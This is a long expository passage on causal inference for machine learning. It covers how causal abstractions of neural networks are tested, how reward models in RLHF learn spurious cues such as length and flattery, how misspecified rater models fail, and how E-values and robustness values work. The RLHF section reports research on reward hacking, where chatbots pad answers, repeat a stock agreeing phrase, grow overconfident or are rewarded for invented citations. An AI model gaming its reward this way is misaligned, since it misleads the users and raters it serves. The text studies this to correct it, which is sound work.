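In IIT, the designers choose the matching parts in advance, but when a network is already trained, researchers have to search for them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under matching interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is. A variable is often spread over many neurons, so researchers apply a mapping to the network's activations, swap part of the result, and map it back. A common method, distributed alignment search, uses a learned rotation, which is a linear mapping.

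A mapping can also construct a variable that the system never computes on its own. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task about two pairs of objects, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural method is to compare each pair and then compare the results. Their example circuit compares the first pair and separately computes the final answer in a single step. It never compares the second pair alone. But the result of that comparison can be worked out from the first result and the final answer, so a mapping that combines them yields a variable that behaves just as the natural method requires.

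Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, without limits on the mapping, this works for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that every layer keeps all inputs distinguishable and can lead to any output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps. If every internal state identifies its input, a complicated enough mapping can in effect look up the algorithm's output after each swap and choose a state that leads to it.

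In experiments, Sutter and colleagues also used networks that couldn't do the task, which was to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. They used a non-linear mapping to match an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, and the interchange accuracy was 100%. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after the model had been fully trained. The experimental results were slightly less general than the theorem, because in another task one algorithm never got much above 50% with any mapping. They attribute this to a mapping that was too small.

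Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem, but reply that a match explains a network's behavior only if it helps to predict what the network will do with new inputs. Suppose a child solves the two-pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work with arrows as soon as the child can tell up from down. A mapping that has only memorized the tested cases gives no basis for that prediction. The experiments of Sutter and colleagues support this reply, because their mapping failed on test sentences with names that hadn't appeared in its training data.

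The defenders also see a reason to prefer linear mappings, since later parts of a network can easily use linearly stored information. They cite work in which variables located with linear mappings helped predict how language models handle new versions of a task. But some networks store information non-linearly, and a linear mapping could miss it.

Linear mappings can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female and connect it to nothing, so the model's behavior doesn't change. A linear mapping can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping the combined variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man can then change "is" to "are", as if the subject's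 gender determined the verb. They also report finding such false variables in real language models, on grammar and two-digit addition tasks.

The model's ordinary behavior exposes the false gender variable. If gender determined the verb, the model would write "are" after "the woman", but it writes "is". Testing on new sentences might not expose the problem, because the extra neuron encodes gender in those too. A false variable that also agreed with the model's ordinary outputs would be harder to catch.

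A close match produced by IIT is stronger evidence than one found by searching through flexible mappings, because the designers choose which parts to match before training. But IIT also trains the network to do well on the score meant to test it, so the match needs checking on new kinds of input and with interventions on the unmatched parts.

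## What happens when reward learning assumes the wrong causes of human approval?

Engineers can't write down a formula for a good chatbot answer, so they train a second network, called a reward model, to score how much people would approve of an answer. It learns from raters who compare two answers to the same prompt. The usual training method, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

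where r_A and r_B are the scores, or rewards, of the two answers. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to write answers with high rewards. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A reward model learns whatever predicts raters' choices, and length often does. In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), an ordinary reward model scored 4,000 answers, and the longer ones tended to get higher rewards. Training a chatbot on such a reward pushes it towards padding, which researchers call reward hacking. Many of their remedies assume that quality causes approval, while length and flattery are only spuriously correlated with it. In a causal graph, this means drawing no arrow from length to approval, which is a strong claim.

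### Which independence should a penalty enforce?

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, defined what it means for a predictor to ignore a spurious feature. Let X be a text, Y the label to predict, and Z the feature that shouldn't matter. X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had been z, with everything else left alone. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant when changing Z alone never changes its output:

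f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

For example, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" shouldn't change the predicted sentiment of a review.

Most datasets contain only one version of each text, so nobody can check this condition directly. But it implies an independence that can be tested in ordinary data. Which independence depends on how the data were generated.

| How the data came about | Example | What an invariant predictor must satisfy |
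|---|---|---|
| The label causes the text | A reviewer writes to explain a star rating; Z is the film's genre | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |
| The text causes the label, and a hidden confounder links Z to the label | Readers vote on whether a review is helpful; Z is its sentiment | f(X) is independent of Z |
| The text causes the label, and Z and the label both affect which cases enter the data | The same votes, but the dataset leaves out some reviews | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |

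(The last row also assumes that the parts of the text that Z affects don't influence the label.)

An invariant predictor can use only the part of the text that Z doesn't affect. When the label causes the text, this part depends on the label, so if the label correlates with Z, the prediction does too, except among texts with the same label. When the text causes the label and a hidden confounder links the label to Z, the usable part of the text is independent of Z overall. But the label is a collider, so comparing only texts with the same label would create a false correlation between that part and Z.

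Veitch and colleagues turned each independence condition into a soft constraint, a penalty equal to λ times a distance between the predictions for Z = 0 and Z = 1. A marginal penalty compares all the texts at once, while a conditional penalty compares texts with the same label.

In one experiment, researchers added a meaningless suffix to the words "the" and "a" in Amazon clothing reviews. The suffix depended on a binary variable Z, and the model had to predict whether the review's score was high or low. The score matched Z in only 30% of the reviews. Since people write a review to explain their score, the conditional penalty is the right one. When the researchers switched the suffixes, the model trained with the conditional penalty changed only 1.4% of its predictions, and the penalty had little effect on accuracy. The lowest rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and strong versions of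 that penalty seriously reduced accuracy.

Suppose half the scores are high and Z is 1 in half the reviews, with high scores in 30% of the reviews where Z = 1 and 70% of those where Z = 0. A perfect predictor that ignores Z will reproduce these shares, and the marginal penalty will penalize the difference between them. A predictor that ignores Z can remove the difference only by making its predictions independent of the score, which leaves it right half the time. But a predictor that uses Z can satisfy the penalty and be right 80% of the time, by predicting a high score for exactly half of each group. The wrong penalty can therefore encourage a predictor to depend on Z, when it should remove that dependence.

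This may explain the results of a second experiment, in which the model predicted whether a product belonged to the "Clothing" category and Z was the review's sentiment. The product affects what people write, so the conditional penalty is again the right one. When the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives, the conditional penalty made the predictions less sensitive to the swap, but the marginal penalty made them *more* sensitive than they were with no penalty. The marginal penalty was right for predicting helpfulness votes, where the text causes the label, and it worked there.

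The matching penalty also gave the best accuracy when the correlation between sentiment and the label changed. Without a penalty, the model that predicted helpfulness votes did worse than chance when sentiment and votes matched in 80% of reviews, up from 30% in its training data.

Even the right penalty can discard useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Because sentiment affects the amount of detail, a predictor that is invariant to sentiment can't use that detail, even if it makes reviews more helpful everywhere. Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant predictor therefore doesn't always have the best worst-case performance.

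### Reward models with a causal constraint

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied these penalties to reward models. In their causal graph, a separate arrow from a spurious factor, such as length or flattery, to the rater's choice represents the rater's bias. They derived the marginal penalty from this graph, but also tried a conditional penalty that treats preferred and rejected answers separately.

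To test for flattery, they put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and at the start of the rejected answer in the rest. They then trained chatbots on the resulting reward models and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 answers for 93% of prompts. The marginal penalty reduced this to 63% and the conditional penalty to 20%.

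The conditional penalty won even though the graph called for the marginal one. The theory of Veitch and colleagues predicts this result, because the researchers placed the phrase according to which answer was preferred. The label determined the spurious feature, so a reward model that judged correctness perfectly would still have given higher average rewards to answers with the phrase. (The prompts had the user suggest the *correct* answer, so the phrase was true. The test measures reliance on a stock phrase more than a tendency to flatter people who are wrong.)

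Another test used reviews in which every positive example mentioned a particular concept, such as comedy in film reviews. On film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced average bias from 18 to 6, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept fell from 74% to 58%, and a model that guessed at random would also show little bias. The marginal penalty reduced bias only to 12 but raised accuracy to 88%. On restaurant and shoe reviews, the conditional penalty improved both bias and accuracy. In a test of discrimination by age, race and gender, the marginal penalty did best overall, scoring 0.058 against 0.121 for the ordinary reward model. Designers therefore can't pick one penalty and use it everywhere.

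These penalties require somebody to name the spurious feature first. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their model, CausalRM, splits its internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and computes the reward from the causal part alone. A second predictor estimates the raters' preferences from the non-causal part, and training removes from that part whatever information makes the estimates accurate.

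CausalRM predicted preferences between dialogue answers with 72.3% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for an ordinary reward model, and the gap was slightly larger on unfamiliar datasets (62.3% against 59.7%). Chatbots trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of familiar mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% for those trained with the ordinary model. Yang and colleagues also ran a test like the one for flattery. They added "Sure, here is the response:" mostly to preferred answers in training, but equally to preferred and rejected answers in testing. The ordinary model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points, and CausalRM's fell by 1.7.

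These gains are real, but the training objective doesn't distinguish causes from correlates. It sorts information by whether it predicts the raters' choices, so a spurious feature that predicts them well belongs in the "causal" part, since training removes it from the other part. The robustness probably comes at least partly from another term in the objective, which limits how much information the causal part can hold.

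The assumption can also enter through the training data. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs of answers designed to separate content quality from wordiness. These pairs give the reward model direct evidence about the effect of changing one while holding the other fixed, but someone still has to decide which extra words count as content.

### When people do want longer answers

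Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that treating length as spurious for every prompt makes reward models less accurate. For example, someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want a longer answer than someone who asks what makes garlic spicy. The researchers tested this claim on pairs of answers to open-ended questions, separating the pairs in which people chose the longer answer from those in which they chose the shorter.

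| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors where people chose the longer answer | Errors where people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | 19% | 64% |
| Trained on data balanced by length | 59% | 44% | 37% |
| Odin, which learns a separate length score and discards it | 58% | 45% | 39% |
| Adaptive, which weights the length score by prompt | 63% | 30% | 47% |

The ordinary model relied far too much on length. The two standard corrections made its errors more even, but reduced its overall accuracy. Bu and colleagues' adaptive model computes

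reward = quality score + w(prompt) × length score

where the network learns from each prompt how much weight w to give to length.

Chatbots trained with these reward models showed the same pattern. The ordinary reward model lengthened the average answer from 198 to 261 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the one trained on balanced data shortened it to 125. When GPT-4o compared the answers, the balanced-data chatbot lost to the ordinary one by 45% to 25%, with the rest tied, while the adaptive one beat the ordinary one by 37% to 28%. The adaptive reward model was also more accurate than both standard corrections on two other datasets and with two other base models. The uncorrected model was slightly more accurate than the adaptive one in three of these four comparisons.

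Bu and colleagues call the pairs in which the longer answer won "length-sensitive", but a longer answer may win for other reasons. A reward model that ignores length should make errors about equally often in these pairs and the others, as Odin nearly does. Its lower accuracy shows that length helped predict raters' choices, but not whether raters wanted the extra length or were biased towards it. Online forums on subjects such as baking and legal advice provide stronger evidence that the right weight for length varies. Human ratings depended on length more in some forums than in others, and the adaptive model's reliance on length followed this pattern more closely than Odin's did.

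A correction for length bias can also assume the wrong shape for the relationship between length and reward. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a small network to learn how reward varied with length. Reward rose steeply among short answers, leveled off among longer ones and sometimes fell slightly among the longest. A penalty that subtracts the same amount for every token is therefore likely to be too weak for short answers and too strong for long ones.

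Some newer reward models have overcorrected for a bias toward long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. They used a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 to 180 words) and a correct answer padded to about 480 words. The oldest model favored the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for wordiness, were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same answer prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure."

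### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Hedging takes words, so a penalty on length also discourages hedging. If the reward model already favors confident answers, the chatbot may become overconfident. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study this kind of failure in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They define reward bias substitution as a correction to one feature of the reward that shifts training pressure onto other features correlated with it.

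To demonstrate it, they trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a leading reward model and subtracted a charge for length:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with a score that fell from 0.72 to 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so the penalty would have looked successful to anyone who checked only length and MMLU.

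With λ = 0, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage. Accuracy fell much more than confidence rose, and the experiment doesn't show that the rise in confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Shorter answers might also be less accurate for other reasons, such as giving the model less room to work out the answer.

A length penalty might also increase flattery. Lamparth and colleagues looked at 14,375 answers by eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than answers that didn't, after accounting for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, however, the length penalty did not significantly change flattery.

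### Why a fixed test can't detect it

Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible results of a correction by whether true quality improves and whether any *other* spurious feature shifts. If quality improves and nothing else shifts, the correction has succeeded. If quality improves but another spurious feature shifts, they call the success contaminated. If quality fails to improve and another feature shifts, that is substitution. If quality falls and nothing else shifts, that is overcorrection. (The remaining possibility is that neither changes.)

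They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can tell these four apart, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The reason lies in how the chatbot responds to the reward. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the ideal result of training is then

P(answer) ∝ P_start(answer) × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of that penalty. So the result depends on which answers the starting model tends to write, as well as on the reward.

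For example, in the linear and Gaussian setting that the proof uses, suppose the reward is length + confidence + quality, only quality matters, and β and all the variances are 1. The correction removes length from the reward. Training then shifts each feature's average by the amount it would have without the correction, minus that feature's correlation with length among the starting model's answers.

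| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | 0 | +0.3 | success |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | contaminated success |
| +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | overcorrection |

The rows differ only in the starting model. Average length falls by 1 in every row, and every row uses the same two reward functions, one with length and one without, so each function's scores on any fixed set of test answers are the same from row to row.

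The proof requires the test answers to come from somewhere other than the starting model, as in the standard benchmarks for reward models. In this example, a tester who sampled the starting model's own answers could measure the correlations and predict the result. Tests based only on how a reward model *ranks* answers also cannot detect changes in the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β, and corrections often change the scale by accident.

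There is also practical evidence for the gap. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the top score on a leading benchmark produced the weakest chatbot. They also retested *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), a method that corrects a trained reward model using only a batch of answers it has already scored. Across all the answers to a set of general prompts, the method cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model is needed to compare answers to the *same* prompt, and in those comparisons the four strongest of the five corrected models tended to give higher rewards to shorter answers. For three of them, this new bias was larger than the original. On mathematics problems, all five tended to give higher rewards to longer answers after the correction.

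### What would show that a correction worked?

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the survey's own retests. Another twelve reported better answers from the trained chatbot but didn't measure whether other spurious features had shifted. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the effect on the chatbot's quality. The published results are therefore consistent with several outcomes, and they don't show that the methods failed. None of the 30 works measured the confidence of the trained chatbot's answers, even though a length penalty is likely to affect it.

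Lamparth and colleagues propose testing the corrected reward by training a chatbot on it briefly, or by having a chatbot write several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Researchers would do the same with the original reward, then compare the results for correctness, length, confidence and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend reporting the scale of the reward and repeating the test with at least two starting models from different families.

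They prove that such measurements are enough to tell the outcomes apart, which is nearly true by definition because they define the outcomes by these changes. The test is hard to use in practice because it needs a measure of true quality and a full list of spurious features. Correcting several features at once has the same limit. A clean result shows that no bias moved to a listed feature, but training could still have favored something that nobody measured.

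The list depends on a causal judgment that preference data can't settle. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature causally spurious if it has no direct effect on true quality. Length probably has one, because a longer answer can be more complete, but it also correlates with hedging and flattery. Several prominent corrections estimate how much a feature such as length contributes to the reward and subtract that contribution, which can remove the useful part too. Weakening the correction will help if it was merely too strong, but rescaling it won't generally fix the problem if length belongs in the reward.

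### When the model of the rater is wrong

Reward models rely on assumptions about the people who give feedback, as well as about which features of an answer deserve approval. The Bradley-Terry formula treats a rater's choice as a noisy report of one underlying reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a person's goals from their behavior, needs a similar assumption about how goals lead to actions.

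In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans argued that a model with a wrong assumption of this kind can predict people's behavior well and still misidentify what they value. Suppose raters prefer an answer with an invented citation to an honest answer 70% of the time because they can't check the source. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the answer with the invented citation a reward advantage of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and predicts future choices correctly. A model in which raters want true citations but can't recognize them fits the same data equally well, as with the two graphs of chess and maths ability. But training a chatbot on the first model would reward it for inventing citations, which the second model implies raters don't want.

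Some mistakes about people do less harm than others. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out which ones matter in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They call a model of behavior robust to a particular mistake if the inferred reward still leads to the right ranking of policies, or at least the right choice of the best one. The standard model of noisy choice is robust to a wrong assumption about *how* noisy people are. If answer A is truly better by 2 but raters are so noisy that they choose it only 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula infers an advantage of 1. The size is wrong but the ranking is right. (In RLHF, the size matters too. With β = 1, training should multiply the odds of A over B by e², or 7.4, but multiplies them by only 2.7.)

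None of the standard models that Skalse and Abate studied is robust to a wrong assumption about how much people discount the future. For example, a student who counts next week's benefits at half their value will watch a film worth 10 tonight instead of studying for a benefit worth 15 next week. A learner that assumes no discounting will conclude that the film is worth more. If an assistant then has to choose which of the two the student gets next week, it will choose the film, although the student would prefer the benefit of studying. Skalse and Abate found in a 2024 follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, that even very mild mistakes about behavior can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

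According to Lamparth and colleagues, Fluri and colleagues proved in 2025 that a policy trained on a reward model with a small average error can still have high regret. The policy may favor answers that were rare in the training data, where a large error adds little to the average.

The assumption of a single underlying reward can also fail. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate the same AI responses about mental health using the same instructions. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. Through interviews, the researchers traced the differences to incompatible clinical approaches. The Bradley-Terry formula treats such disagreement as noise, so a reward model trained on the pooled ratings may learn a compromise that none of the three psychiatrists would endorse. Collecting more ratings would only make the estimate of that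 compromise more precise.

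## How wrong would the assumption have to be to change the conclusion?

Every causal graph of a real situation leaves something out, so a critic can always name a missing confounder. Whether it matters depends on how strong it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. In the 1950s, some statisticians suggested that a hidden trait, perhaps genetic, made people both smoke and develop lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that if smokers have nine times the risk of nonsmokers, a trait that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could name such a trait.

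Their argument is an early example of sensitivity analysis. The analyst keeps the graph, adds a violation of the assumption at a stated strength, recalculates the result, and increases the strength until the conclusion fails. The analyst usually can't estimate the violation's actual strength from the data and correct for it, so people who know the subject have to judge whether a violation strong enough to change the conclusion is plausible.

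### The E-value

Epidemiologists often report an effect as a risk ratio, the risk in one group divided by the risk in another. A hidden confounder can inflate a risk ratio by at most the factor

B = (RR_EU × RR_UD) / (RR_EU + RR_UD − 1)

Here RR_EU is how many times as common the confounder is among exposed people as among unexposed people, and RR_UD is the factor by which it multiplies the risk of the outcome. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) applies the formula to a study in which babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed babies. The study controlled for income and education but not for the mother's smoking. Suppose smoking is twice as common among mothers who don't breastfeed and makes such a death up to four times as likely. Then B = 8/5 = 1.6, and the true risk ratio is still at least 3.9/1.6,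 or about 2.4.

An analyst who wants a result to look solid could choose low values for both strengths. VanderWeele and Ding avoid the choice by setting both equal to one number, E, and finding the value at which B equals the observed risk ratio. Solving E²/(2E − 1) = RR gives the E-value:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

To explain away a risk ratio of 2, a confounder would have to be 2 + √2 = 3.41 times as common among exposed people and multiply the risk by the same factor. If either factor is lower, the other has to be higher. If the risk ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it before calculating.

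| Outcome | Observed ratio (95% interval) | E-value | E-value for the end of the interval nearest 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby's death from respiratory infection, formula against breastfeeding | 3.9 (1.8 to 8.7) | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Mother's ovarian cancer, breastfeeding against not | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.8) | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Childhood leukemia, breastfeeding against not | 0.80 (0.71 to 0.91) | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The link with leukemia is statistically clearer (p < 0.001) than the link with ovarian cancer (p = 0.006), but a much weaker confounder could explain the leukemia link. More data makes a p-value smaller without removing confounding.

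An E-value refers only to confounding that remains after adjusting for the variables already in the analysis. The same E-value is therefore more reassuring in a study that controlled for income, occupation and wealth than in one that controlled only for a college degree. A confounder as strong as the E-value could explain the result, but it may not if it is rare.

Some analysts require only that the product of the two strengths reach the observed risk ratio. *The impossible confounder* uses this simpler condition to consider whether hidden differences between people could explain the apparent effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines. The condition is necessary but far from sufficient. For a risk ratio of 2, strengths of 1.41 each would meet it, but B would be only 1.09.

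### The robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) developed a similar measure for linear regression in *Making sense of sensitivity*. Their example is a survey of refugees from Darfur, in western Sudan, where the government and an allied militia attacked villages in 2003 and 2004. People whom the attackers had physically injured scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 index of pro-peace attitudes. Cinelli and Hazlett control for village and sex, arguing that the attackers singled out women for sexual violence but otherwise harmed people within a village indiscriminately.

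Bombs may have fallen more often on village centers, where people may have held different views. If injured people were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the center, the omitted-variable formula implies that living there would have to raise the index by 0.097/0.25, or about 0.39, to account for the whole effect. Cinelli and Hazlett find a difference that large hard to believe in small, fairly uniform villages.

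Other confounders, such as political attitudes, have no natural unit. For these, Cinelli and Hazlett express strength as a share of variance:

|bias| = standard error × √df × √( R²_Y × R²_X / (1 − R²_X) )

The confounder explains a share R²_X of the variation in the treatment that the controls leave unexplained, and a share R²_Y of the variation in the outcome that the controls and the treatment leave unexplained. The degrees of freedom, df, are roughly the number of people minus the number of coefficients.

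The robustness value, RV, is the share at which a confounder that explains equally much of both would reduce the estimate to zero. Setting the bias equal to the estimate gives RV/√(1 − RV) = f, where f is the estimate's t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) divided by √df. In the Darfur study, t is 4.18 and there are 783 degrees of freedom:

f = 4.18/√783 = 0.149, so f² = 0.0223
RV = ½ × ( √(f⁴ + 4f²) − f² ) = ½ × (0.2995 − 0.0223) = 0.139

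A confounder that explains 13.9% of the remaining variation in both injury and attitudes would remove the estimated effect, and one that explains less of both would not. A confounder that explains 7.6% of both would be enough to make the effect statistically insignificant at the 5% level. If the confounder explained all the remaining variation in attitudes, it would need to explain only 2.2% of the remaining variation in injury to remove the effect.

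To judge whether 13.9% is large, Cinelli and Hazlett compare it with an observed variable, sex, which was probably the most visible trait that affected whom the attackers harmed within a village. A hidden confounder as strong as sex would explain about 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes and 1% of that in injury. In *sensemakr*, a tutorial for the accompanying software, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett also use the village as a benchmark.

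| Strength of the hidden confounder | Effect that would remain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.097 |
| As strong as sex | 0.075 |
| Twice as strong as sex | 0.053 |
| Three times as strong as sex | 0.030 (no longer significant) |
| One tenth as strong as village | 0.020 |
| One fifth as strong as village | −0.068 |

These comparisons need a correction that many earlier analysts left out. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a treatment with no effect and two equally strong, independent confounders, one observed and one hidden. The regression estimated an effect of 0.5. An analyst who took the observed confounder's strength directly from that regression would conclude that adjusting for an equally strong hidden one would reduce the estimate to 0.31, but it would actually reduce it to zero. Both confounders affect the treatment, which makes it a collider, so controlling for it makes them correlate and distorts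 the observed one's apparent strength.

### Relaxing other assumptions

Paul Rosenbaum's bounds apply to studies that pair each treated person with an untreated person who has the same recorded characteristics. If nothing hidden affects treatment, each member of a pair was equally likely to be the treated one. Rosenbaum lets their odds of treatment differ by up to a factor Γ, so each member's probability of being the treated one lies between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ). The analyst then calculates the largest possible p-value for each Γ.

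Suppose that in each of 100 pairs exactly one person recovered, and that in 70 of the pairs it was the treated person. With Γ = 1, a result this lopsided would almost never happen by chance. With Γ = 1.5, the least favorable p-value is about 2.5%, and with Γ = 1.6 it is about 5%. The conclusion fails if hidden differences could make one person's odds of treatment 1.6 times the other's.

Conley, Hansen and Rossi relax the assumption that an instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment. Suppose a lottery raises the share of people who receive a treatment by 20 percentage points and raises the average outcome by 0.1. If the assumption holds, the treatment's effect is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. If the lottery also has a direct effect γ on the outcome, the treatment's effect is

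(0.1 − γ) / 0.2

A direct effect of 0.02 lowers the answer to 0.4, and one of 0.1 lowers it to zero. Conley, Hansen and Rossi report the results for a range of plausible values of γ, or weight each value by how plausible it is. A direct effect changes the answer more when the instrument is weak. If the lottery had raised treatment by only 5 points, a direct effect of 0.02 would have moved the answer by 0.4 instead of 0.1.

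In breakdown analysis, which Masten and Poirier developed, the analyst starts from a conclusion and looks for the weakest assumptions that still support it. When two assumptions are in doubt, a curve called the breakdown frontier separates the combinations of violations under which the conclusion still holds from those that could overturn it. Suppose the lottery's organizers also favored healthier people, which raised the winners' average outcome by κ. The treatment then has a positive effect only if γ + κ is less than 0.1. An analyst who tests one violation at a time will find that the effect stays positive when either is almost 0.1, but the effect disappears when both are 0.05.

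### Errors too small to correct

An error that would matter with unlimited data may be smaller than the noise in a small sample. Rutsch, Magliacane and van der Pas (2025), in *Finite sample-optimal adjustment sets in linear Gaussian causal models*, derive the sample size below which leaving out a known confounder gives a more accurate estimate on average than adjusting for it.

For example, suppose the treatment has no effect, every variable has a variance of 1, and a confounder affects the treatment with strength 0.7 and the outcome with strength 0.1. Leaving the confounder out biases the estimate by 0.07. Controlling for it removes the bias but also about half of the variation in the treatment, which nearly doubles the variance of the estimate. Under Rutsch and colleagues' formula, leaving the confounder out gives the lower average squared error in samples of fewer than about 200 people.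 In practice, the analyst has to estimate these strengths, which is hardest in the small samples where the trade-off matters.

### Criticisms and replies

Ioannidis, Tan and Blum object in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values* (2019) that an E-value only transforms the estimated effect and so adds no information. They also worry that researchers will use the number, which software produces automatically, as an excuse not to think about confounding. In *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (2020), the same three researchers found 516 E-values in 87 papers. Only 14 of those papers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main findings.

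Some papers use E-values mechanically. *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis* cites 1.25 as the E-value typically required for an effect to be considered potentially causal. A risk ratio of only 1.04 reaches that threshold.

VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, reply that misuse calls for better reporting. They reject fixed cut-offs, and want researchers to name the confounders they suspect and to compare the E-value with the strengths of variables that they or others have measured. Only 34 of the 87 papers named a specific confounder. They also point out that the usual alternative is worse, because 52 of 69 comparison papers from the same journals that didn't use E-values didn't discuss unmeasured confounding. Ioannidis and colleagues are right that the E-value adds nothing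 to the data, but a critic can use it to judge how strong a confounder to look for.

In *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, Sjölander and Greenland (2022) show that confounders can be much stronger than the E-value and still bias an estimate only slightly. They studied anti-inflammatory painkillers and later psychiatric diagnoses in 288,253 Swedish cancer patients, and treated 14 recorded variables as the only confounders. The risk ratio was 1.15 after controlling for all 14 and 1.24 after controlling for none, a bias of about 7%. The E-value of the uncontrolled estimate was 1.79, but the true strengths of the 14 confounders, taken together, were 9.93 and 261.

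The strengths are this large because they are defined by the most extreme combination of the 14 variables, however few patients have it. A low E-value can therefore cause needless alarm, since much stronger confounders may barely bias the estimate. Many modest confounders may also exceed a high E-value together, which can make it falsely reassuring. VanderWeele and Mathur had already conceded part of this. They recommend the E-value mainly for a single hidden confounder, and think that data missing three or four important ones probably can't answer the question anyway.

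The choice of benchmark can also be criticized as arbitrary. In Darfur, the effect survives a confounder three times as strong as sex but not one a fifth as strong as village. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett answer that village is the main determinant of both violence and attitudes, and that once the regression controls for village, another confounder even a fraction as strong is unlikely. Their argument is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge of the attacks, not on the regression. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that a weak benchmark makes any result look robust, and they refuse to name a robustness value that counts as safe.

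The comparison also gets harder when the controls correlate with the omitted variable, as occupation probably does with wealth in Darfur. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) reports that earlier methods can then lead to wrong conclusions about robustness.

Finally, most of these tools vary only one kind of violation. VanderWeele and Ding say that researchers must consider measurement error, selection and missing data separately. A breakdown frontier can combine two violations, but with five or six it becomes hard to draw, and it is hard to judge which combinations are plausible. Reversed arrows don't fit the approach well either, because an arrow's direction can't be changed by degrees, so an analyst has to compare whole graphs.

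### A fair predictor under hidden confounding

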